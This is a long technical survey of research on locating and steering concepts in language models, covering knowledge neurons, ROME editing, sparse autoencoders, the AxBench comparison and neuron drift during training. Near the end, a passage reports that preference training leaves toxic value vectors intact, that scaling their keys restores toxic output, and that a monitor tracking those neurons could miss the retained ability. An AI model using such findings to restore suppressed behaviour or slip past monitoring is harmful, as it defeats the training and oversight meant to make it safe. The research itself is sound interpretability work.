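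The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which can go with singular nouns but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together and don't store knowledge of grammar or facts. A neuron for "usually plural" could still be useful for control, but an edit tied to particular words may not carry over to others.

The editing method ROME rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer, but the change may not carry over to a reworded prompt. After ROME had changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

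The neurons found for a fact can also depend on its wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for knowledge neurons separately for each phrasing of a fact, then computed the share of these neurons that appeared for more than one phrasing. For 77% of the facts in LLaMA3-8b, this share was below the researchers' threshold under each of three search methods. The percentage depends on the threshold, but even the facts above it had an average share of only 16% to 19%, depending on the method.

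When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons found for one phrasing of such a fact, the edit's success score was 0.34 for that phrasing but only 0.04 for the others. Erasing all the neurons found for any of the phrasings raised the score for the others to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity and damaged its answers to unrelated questions. Anyone steering with a short list of neurons must likewise choose between missing some contexts and disrupting the whole model.

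### Does location predict where editing works?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps to edit it. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. This method adds noise to the vectors for a sentence's subject, such as "The Space Needle", until the model can no longer complete the sentence with "Seattle", and then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability of the right answer recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

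The researchers then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, in one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. The tracing results, which show how much information about the fact each layer carries, were a poor guide to where edits would score highest. The correlation between tracing results and edit scores was slightly negative in layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing result for that fact raised this to 94.8%.

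Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for location to explain. An edit only has to add a strong enough signal for the new answer, and the residual stream carries that signal forward whether or not the edited layer stored the old fact.

Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that were closer to the tracing procedure. In one, the edit had to restore the correct answer from a noisy input, and tracing did help predict success. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

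A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a concept is located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) argues that judging a location requires knowing what the best possible intervention there could achieve. For FreeCtrl, this would mean optimising the weights of the politics vectors and of an equally large set of random vectors, then comparing how well each set steers.

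These experiments don't rule out a link between where a concept is found and where steering works. They concern whole layers and permanent changes to the weights, while FreeCtrl and GCAV leave the weights unchanged and add vectors as the model runs. In GCAV's sentiment test, the layers where the classifier was most accurate were roughly the best to steer, but the test compared only six groups of layers for one attribute in one model.

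### Changing the readout but not the answer

GCAV sets the steering strength so that its own classifier detects the topic, but this does not guarantee that the model will write about it. In the two-number example, steering moves h along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the output vector for the word "goal" is (0.8, −0.6), its dot product with the steering direction is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Steering can then raise the classifier's probability of sports from 0.7% to 95% without directly changing the score of "goal". Later layers may turn the change into higher scores for sports words, or they may counteract it.

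In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) measured both effects for personality traits. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a standard questionnaire for the "Big Five" traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness, and asked it to name the trait each statement describes. They ranked the feed-forward neurons for each trait by average precision, as Suau and colleagues had done for other concepts.

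They first tested the effect on a linear probe that predicts the trait from the residual stream. In layer 16, they set the top 30% of neurons for a target trait to values near the highest those neurons reached on statements about that trait, and set the neurons for the true trait to very low values. The probe then switched to the target trait in more than 80% of trials for some traits, and it rarely switched to a third one. When they lowered the neurons for the true trait without raising any others, the probe's predictions mostly scattered among the remaining traits.

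The effect on the model's own answers was weaker, although this time the researchers changed the top 30% of neurons across the whole model. The best results were around 50%. Extraversion was the easiest trait to produce. When the target was agreeableness or negative emotionality, the model named the target about as often as it named a trait that was neither the target nor the true one, often extraversion. The neurons for extraversion overlapped more with those for other traits, which may explain these errors. Conscientiousness and open-mindedness were hard to produce at all.

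The researchers chose the neurons, set their values and tested the effects using the same 60 statements, which probably makes the interventions look better than they would on new text. The comparison also favors the probe, because it read the stream in the same layer as the change, whereas the change had to pass through the rest of the model to affect the answer.

The task was still much simpler than writing about politics. The model only had to produce a single token from a list of five labels, yet changing nearly a third of its feed-forward neurons often failed to produce the target label. When Harada and Hamada changed only the neurons in layer 16, where the probe's output had been easy to change, the model almost never gave the target label.

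## Are learned features better units than neurons?

Harada and Hamada changed nearly a third of a model's feed-forward neurons and often still didn't get the trait they wanted. Perhaps neurons are the wrong parts to change. If a model stores concepts in superposition, as overlapping combinations of neurons, most neurons help represent several concepts. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore tried to find these combinations, which they call features. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first model's activations.

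### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model with one layer and 512 feed-forward neurons. Let x be the list of the 512 coefficients at one token. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, b and cᵢ are learned constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list of all the fᵢ is the sparse code. The decoder uses this code to rebuild x:

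x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, with a length of 1. Training adjusts the vectors and constants to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, weighted by λ, which favours codes with few active features. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than neurons could copy x and learn nothing useful.

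In the earlier example of three topics in two neurons, sports text gives the neurons the values −0.5 and 0.87. If every feature stood for a single neuron, two features would have to be active to rebuild this vector, and the penalty would be 1.37λ. A single feature in the sports direction can rebuild it with an activity of 1 and a penalty of only λ, so the penalty makes training favour that feature.

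Like a neuron, a feature both detects something, through its encoder vector, and adds something, through its direction dᵢ. But the loss only rewards reconstructing x from few features, and doesn't measure how a feature affects the language model's output.

Training also doesn't name the features, so a language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short label. The website Neuronpedia publishes such labels for Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labels written by people instead. They ran Gemma 2 on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts by topic. A feature was labeled "formula-1" if the share of a post's tokens on which it was active predicted that tag well.

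To steer with a feature, they set its activity to a chosen value α and keep everything else, including the part of x that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The result is

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ) dᵢ

Steering with a feature therefore means adding a direction, as GCAV does, but the autoencoder found the direction without anyone specifying the concept in advance.

### The evidence from 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues turned to autoencoders after failing to build a model whose neurons each responded to a single concept. They had tried to prevent superposition by allowing only a few neurons, or even one, to be active at a time, but the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain why using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally common patterns, A, B, C or D, and each leads to a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model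 predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The neuron that mixes two patterns gives better predictions, so training can produce mixed neurons even without superposition.

The researchers trained the autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and mainly studied one with 4,096 features. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, whereas the typical feature was easier to interpret. The researchers looked for a single number to show whether an autoencoder was working, as the loss does for a language model, but found none satisfactory.

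In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the reissued paper on that work, compares random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features. The neurons were much harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The features also scored higher on an automated rating of specificity. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the researchers used it to steer the model towards answers about the bridge.

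Like Geva and colleagues' random sample of value vectors, these 50 neurons tell us little about the ones that somebody would select for control.

### Building the features into the model

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) changed the language model itself. They gave each attention head a list of learned vectors, called codes, and replaced the head's output with the sum of the eight codes most similar to it. They then fine-tuned the model to work with this restriction. A code is either on or off, so steering with it doesn't require choosing a strength.

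To find codes for topics, they kept those that were active on more than half the tokens of some text, then read other texts that activated the same codes. For football, they found 18 codes in eight attention heads. To steer the model, they activated the topic codes at every token, replacing either one of a head's eight codes or all of them. A simple word-based classifier then counted how many of the generated texts mentioned the topic:

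| Topic | Unsteered | One code per head replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

These effects are large, although a text only had to mention the topic to count. The restriction also lowered the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

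Tamkin and colleagues also compared codes with neurons. They picked codes that seemed to follow a simple rule, such as "years beginning with 2", and wrote a text-matching pattern for each rule. They then searched for the neuron that best matched each pattern. The codes' average precision was more than 30% higher than the neurons'. However, the comparison favours the codes, because the researchers picked them for seeming to follow simple rules.

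### Do two autoencoders find the same features?

If features were the model's real building blocks, training a second autoencoder on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They trained autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

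Features have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one autoencoder with a different feature in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vector and matching by direction gave it the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

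Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 for predicting where the feature was active, well above the average of 0.72. So a single autoencoder misses some interpretable features, and the model may represent a topic even if the autoencoder has no feature for it.

The overlap rose with longer training, fell with more features, and was higher with the L1 penalty than with a newer method that keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% overlap in GPT-2 with smaller autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of what the model uses.

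Neurons don't have this problem as long as the model stays the same. Two researchers who study GPT-2 medium will find the same vector at (17, 1620), but two who train autoencoders on it may get different politics features.

### Some stable features are neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that recur across training runs are mostly copies of neurons. They studied transcoders, which learn to imitate a feed-forward layer, and looked for "neuron features", whose encoder vector and direction both closely match those of a single neuron. They trained transcoders of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The smallest had about 33,000 features, of which 8,100 were neuron features. About 94% of these appeared again in a second training run, compared with about 9% of the others.

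In late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Early layers had almost no neuron features. The share also depends heavily on the transcoder, and was only 13% to 25% in the ones Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves.

This seems to conflict with *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which found that features mostly didn't track individual neurons. But those features came from the residual stream, where the outputs of many layers add up. A transcoder imitates a single layer, so its features are more likely to match that layer's neurons.

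Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how well each kind of unit can replace the real layer. They kept only the 50 or so most active neurons per token and trained a linear correction for the layer's output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than a transcoder did, even though the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately, so some of what a transcoder reconstructs makes little difference to the predictions. Without the correction, the neurons did worse than the transcoder.

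Features were clearly better at narrow patterns. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the best feature and the best neuron, then checked the text that activated each one most. The feature was active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never was. Yet the neurons' average detection score for these phrases was 0.988 out of 1, so again a high score didn't mean that a neuron was specific.

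### Tracing an answer through neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests whether features give a simpler account of how a model reaches an answer. The task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". A circuit is a small set of units that can produce this behaviour. To test one, the researchers set every unit of the same type outside it to its average activation and measured the gap m between the scores of the right and the wrong verb:

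faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the gap in the intact model and m_none is the gap when all units are set to their averages. If m_full is 4, m_none is 0, and a circuit of 200 neurons gives a gap of 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 95%.

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, about as small as circuits built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the numbers in the feed-forward layer's output instead of the neurons' coefficients. Circuits built from those numbers needed about 100 times as many units. The newer comparison also used a better method for estimating how much each neuron contributes.

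They then traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, and they sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Because they chose both the neurons and the steering strengths by hand, the experiment shows that such groups exist but doesn't show that they can be found automatically for any question.

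Both tasks end in a single word, whereas writing a passage about politics requires many choices. The study doesn't test whether a few hundred neurons could control them all.

### How well do features steer?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared features with simpler methods of detecting and steering concepts. (This isn't the team that audited 17 models.) They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, using the published labels of Gemma Scope features. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. For steering, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

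score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
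| Feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, uses labelled examples to learn one direction for both detection and steering. The difference of averages is also a direction, calculated by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it.

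Features did badly at both detection and steering when Wu and colleagues chose them by their labels. Choosing them with labelled examples instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, about as good as counting words, but didn't improve steering. The researchers acknowledge that poor labels are at least part of the problem. Automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. If a label is wrong, steering with the feature can't produce the concept, however good the feature is.

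### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. They give every feature two scores, both based on the top 20 words in its vocabulary projection. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20 words.

For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and make the feature very active. They then look at whichever of the 20 words now ranks highest:

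P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature raised − P without

Here p is the word's probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The rank hardly matters in practice, because a word with a probability of at least 1% can't rank lower than 100th, and in a vocabulary of 100,000 that rank reduces P by at most 0.1%. The score is therefore close to the increase in probability of the feature's best word.

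Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the model, and high output scores of the last third. For example, a feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for "primary" and an output score of almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 for "hair" and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

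The few features with high scores for both input and output tended to promote words that follow their top word. One whose top word was "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over. Arad and colleagues suggest that such features may be less suitable for steering, despite their high output scores.

They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out features with low output scores:

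| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but features scored higher in their repeat of the test than in the original even before they applied the filter. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by only 1.2 in layer 31. The filter also excludes concepts without a responsive feature from the averages, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all concepts. In a separate random sample, even the threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the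 features, so the feature for a topic someone wants to steer towards may be among those removed.

The success of the output score gives some support to FreeCtrl, which also selects units by their effect on the output. However, both methods have the same weakness: they test units at a very high strength.

### Do better labels help?

Jørgensen and Hansen tested their Stack Exchange features on the AxBench task in two layers of Gemma 2 9B. They took tags from 11 forums, including politics and sports, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Features from several forums steered the model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

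Applying the output score as an extra filter made only a modest difference, which is surprising given Arad and colleagues' results. Selecting features by tag may already have removed most of the poor ones, since the researchers used only tags with at least 50 posts and kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Because of that selection, the result shows only that some features for common topics steer well. There may be no good feature for a topic chosen in advance. The researchers also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a similar set of autoencoders.

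Even a feature with the right label can be hard to use. Jørgensen and Hansen, who call feature steering "controlled damage", asked a model for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, while steering with the feature for China. The model recommended sights in Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept and 0 for following the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

Other work from 2026 also suggests that the difficulty lies in selecting features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest activation statistics were not the best for steering across several tasks. Features whose directions resembled that of a trained probe worked about as well, which suggests that several features can share one concept. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make Llama 3 8B write in Hindi or Spanish. They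 multiplied each feature's selectivity for the language by its effect on the output, so a feature had to score high on both to rank highly.

A late layer isn't always the best place to look for such features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also discards features with little effect on the output. Of the features it kept in a 9-billion-parameter model, 46% in layer 36 didn't respond enough even at the highest strength tested, compared with 2.7% in layer 20.

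### Which unit for which purpose?

An autoencoder is most useful to somebody who doesn't yet know what to look for. It can find narrow patterns, such as two-word phrases, that have no dedicated neuron. Training more than one autoencoder, each from different random starting weights, would show which features depend on those weights.

I would start with neurons when tracing how a model reaches a particular answer. They need no extra training, they introduce no reconstruction error, and other researchers can check the same neurons. This advice applies mostly to late layers, where neurons and learned features overlap more. Groups of neurons may be a good compromise. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) reports that such groups were as easy to interpret as autoencoder features and better at steering the model.

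Recognising a known topic such as politics requires neither neurons nor learned features. Given labelled examples, the difference between the model's average activations on text with and without a concept detects that concept slightly better than the best autoencoder feature, and counting words does almost as well.

Prompting is the control method to beat in any model that follows instructions. In models that don't, such as GPT-2 medium, how one chooses a unit seems to matter more than whether it is a neuron or a feature. A politics feature chosen because it is active on political text could easily steer worse than a value vector chosen because it makes political words more likely. A direct test would compare FreeCtrl's value vectors with autoencoder features in the same model, using the same openings and selecting both kinds of unit by their effect on the output. It would measure how often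 each produces a readable passage about politics.

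## Do the same units keep carrying a concept?

The address (17, 1620) refers to a unit in one particular set of weights. Developers often train a model for longer, fine-tune it, or replace it with a new one trained from scratch, and a list of such addresses may not apply afterwards. FreeCtrl provides evidence that its rankings hold for different prompts, but it kept the weights the same, so this evidence doesn't show whether the rankings hold after the weights change.

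### Neurons keep changing after behaviour has settled

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenCoder-1.5B, the code-writing model Wilam also used for concept profiles. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam followed 169 Python constructs, such as the for loop, while the model trained on two trillion tokens. In neuroscience, representational drift means that the neurons behind a representation change over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same.

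Wilam examined 35 checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training. At each checkpoint, a construct's carriers are the 7,373 neurons (5% of the model's 147,456) that respond most to the construct compared with the same word outside that role.

When Wilam made lists from two draws of prompts at the same checkpoint, the lists typically shared 84% of their neurons. A difference of 16% between two checkpoints could therefore be noise, and only a larger difference counts as drift.

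The model's behaviour settled early in training. For 16 constructs, Python's grammar largely determines what comes next at certain points, such as the colon after "for x in y". Wilam tracked the model's loss at these points in 24 series of measurements. From 84 billion tokens (4% of training) onward, the loss stayed flat in 20 series and rose in the other four.

Late in training, about 46% of the units carrying a typical construct dropped out of the set over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, roughly 4% to 6% of the whole run. After subtracting noise, the figure is 30%. This turnover kept slowing, but it hadn't stopped for any of the 169 constructs.

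Wilam also removed the carriers and measured how much more the loss rose than it did after removing the same number of random units. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, so an extra loss of 0.40 multiplies that probability by e^(−0.40), or 0.67.

| Model tested at | Carriers removed | Median extra loss (95% interval) | Effect on the right token's probability |
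|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens | Current set | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.14) | × 0.94 |
| 84 billion tokens | Current set | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.66) | × 0.78 |
| 2 trillion tokens | Current set | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | × 0.67 |
| 2 trillion tokens | Set from 84 billion tokens | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.42) | × 0.87 |

The model came to depend more on its current carriers, even though its behaviour at these points had stopped improving. By the end, only 14% of the neurons in the old set were still carriers, and removing the old set did not do detectably more harm than removing a random set.

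The old sets probably still mattered for some constructs. For four of the 14 constructs with an old set to test, removing it did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets. Chance alone would rarely produce even one such case.

In 57% of cases where a neuron left a set, it returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% for similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time. The median absence was 10,000 steps. But the earlier set never reassembled. For 167 constructs, the set at each checkpoint was always most similar to the one at a neighbouring checkpoint. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry the construct, with a different sample of them in the set as training continues.

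The information was still there at the three trained checkpoints tested, where linear classifiers could detect the constructs with a median accuracy of at least 99.8%. But because each checkpoint needs its own classifier, this doesn't show that one direction would have worked across checkpoints.

### Could the test have missed a stable set?

To test whether the method could detect settling, Wilam altered the measured curves so that the carriers stopped changing at a known point in training. The method detected more than 99% of abrupt stops placed between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and it gave no false alarms on the unaltered curves. It also detected nearly all gradual stops placed at up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 or 1.5 trillion, so the carriers may still settle gradually late in training.

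Wilam expected the units carrying each concept to settle, and the original rule identified twelve constructs as settling, all at the same late checkpoint. This was an error caused by checkpoint spacing. Checkpoints near the end of training could be compared only with nearby ones, and the sets of units differ less over short distances. Wilam corrected the rule after seeing the data, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the 30% change late in training doesn't depend on that rule.

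The cause of the drift is uncertain. One theory, derived for a much simpler network, is that training noise keeps moving the weights in ways that don't affect the loss. It predicts slower drift for common inputs, but Wilam found no such pattern. The data best fit the explanation that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training moves between them. In a separate branch of training with a falling learning rate, drift slowed for all 169 constructs, but the training data changed at the same time, so either change could be responsible.

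These results are about grammar and come from one run of one small model, with generated Python prompts. Neurons for politics or sports might be more stable or less stable. The carrier sets are also much larger than a single entry on FreeCtrl's list, although sets limited to the top 1% of neurons didn't become stable either.

Whether the same neurons persist seems to depend on how researchers choose them. Wilam cites work by Yao and colleagues (2026) in which the number of neurons that contributed to matching verbs with their subjects in Pythia fell from 555 to a few dozen, which then largely persisted. By contrast, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the most important 1% of neurons for facts in OLMo-7B overlapped by at most 10.2% between widely spaced checkpoints.

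### Does the same happen for subject matter?

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. They used text about medicine and mathematics, as well as chat, Chinese text and code. They scored a neuron's importance by combining its coefficient, the length of its value vector and the weight that routing gave to its block.

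They then ranked the neurons at different stages of training and computed the rank correlations between stages.

| Comparison | First set of models | Second set of models |
|---|---|---|
| Successive checkpoints in original training | 0.94 (OLMoE) | 0.84 (OpenMoE) |
| First and last checkpoints in original training | 0.34 (OLMoE) | 0.45 (OpenMoE) |
| Before and after training on example answers | 0.97 (OLMoE) | 0.85 (Instella) |
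| Successive stages after that | above 0.99 (OLMoE) | above 0.99 (Instella) |

The ranking changed a great deal during original training and hardly at all during the final stages, which include training on people's preferences. The rows can't be used to compare how fast the ranking changed, because the spacing of the checkpoints differs between models and stages.

Zhou and colleagues also found that neurons can reorganise while the routing stays nearly the same, so a block may keep its place in the ranking while the important neurons inside it change. These correlations cover all the neurons in a layer, including many unimportant ones, so they don't show how many of the top medical neurons remained at the top. But they suggest that drift isn't limited to Python grammar.

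### Do separately trained models have the same neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 medium models trained from scratch with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated most closely with its own.

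With 98,304 candidates, the best match will look fairly good by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the activations within each layer, and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = best match with real neurons − best match with mixed neurons

They averaged this excess over the four other copies and called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5. For example, if the real matches averaged 0.80 and the mixed ones 0.25, the excess would be 0.55 and the neuron would count as universal.

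Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3% of the total, passed the threshold, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they had no principled way to set. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher, at 4.16%, in GPT-2 small. The copies could still have learned the same concepts, because a concept could be in one neuron in one copy and spread over several in another.

The most common universal neurons respond to a particular word or part of a word. Others respond to medical text or to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. In later layers, nearly all universal neurons clearly affect the output vocabulary, for example by promoting or suppressing a group of tokens. Some value vectors like those FreeCtrl selects might therefore have counterparts in a retrained model, usually at a similar depth. Their indices would differ, so a user would have to find them again from their behaviour.

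Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons through the training of five copies of GPT-2 small. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% three quarters of the way through. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

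This looks more stable than the Python carriers, but it measures something else, because here a neuron counts as persistent if it has a close match in another copy at both checkpoints. The researchers didn't test whether the neuron still responded to the same text, so its role and its match could in principle both have changed.

Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the universal neurons greatly changed the model's predictions, while removing all the others had little effect. If the second test did remove all the others, it removed about 95% of the feed-forward neurons, which should have seriously damaged the model. The result is hard to accept without more detail about the comparison.

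### Preference training leaves the toxicity vectors in place

Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the neuron at a given position in the model is still related to the one that was there before. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to value vectors in GPT-2 medium when training makes the model less toxic. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to favour the preferred one while staying close to the original model.

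They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the residual stream, then selected the 128 value vectors most similar to the classifier's direction. One of them, (19, 770), promotes swear words, and another, (12, 771), promotes words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting a scaled copy of (19, 770) from the residual stream at the final layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

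DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. Every part of the model, including these vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons responded less strongly because small changes to many earlier value vectors added up to a shift in the residual stream, away from the patterns that activate those neurons.

For example, suppose a neuron has the key (1, 0) and an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the stream is (0.5, 2), its dot product with the key gives a coefficient of 0.5. If training shifts the stream to (0.05, 2), the coefficient falls to 0.05, and the neuron adds only a tenth as much to the stream even though its key and value vector haven't changed. Multiplying the key by ten brings the coefficient back to 0.5.

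Lee and colleagues did the same with seven toxic neurons in the trained model. Multiplying their keys by ten raised the toxicity score to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and barely changed perplexity. Evidently, the value vectors could still produce toxic text.

This doesn't prove that DPO worked mainly by lowering those neurons' activations. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in four models. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO, then compared the resulting drop in toxicity with the drop produced by DPO itself.

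| Model | Original toxicity | Only toxic neurons changed | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The remaining effect came from small shifts across the feed-forward layers. Slightly more than half of all neurons changed in a way that reduced toxicity, and the rest changed in a way that increased it. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the changes that reduced toxicity, it fell more than with DPO in GPT-2 medium and Mistral and slightly less in the other two models. A large effect is unsurprising because they left out the changes that increased toxicity.

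In all four models, the value vectors before DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those after it, which supports the earlier finding that they barely change. A list of the words each vector promotes would therefore remain largely correct. But the coefficients of the toxic neurons fall, so a monitor that tracked them could fail to show that the model had kept the ability to write toxic text.

FreeCtrl might be less affected, because it sets the weights of its value vectors by hand instead of relying on the keys to activate them. Its list of vectors for GPT-2 medium would probably still work after similar training, though these experiments tested toxicity, not topics.

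### Other kinds of fine-tuning

DPO may be an easy test of whether units keep their concepts, because it discourages large departures from the original model. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, training on example answers changed the neuron rankings more than DPO did. But nearly all the entities Yona and colleagues tested in Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron after instruction tuning, so some single-neuron results carry over.

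Neurons chosen for their causal effect may transfer better between versions of a model than those chosen for their activation. *CRANE* (2026) identified neurons tied to particular languages in the base version of Llama-2-7B, then removed the same positions from the chat version. Removing the neurons chosen for their causal effect still damaged the intended language, most clearly for Vietnamese, while removing those chosen for their activation had small and inconsistent effects. The causally chosen neurons therefore kept some of their influence, but this doesn't show that a new search of the chat model would find the same neurons.

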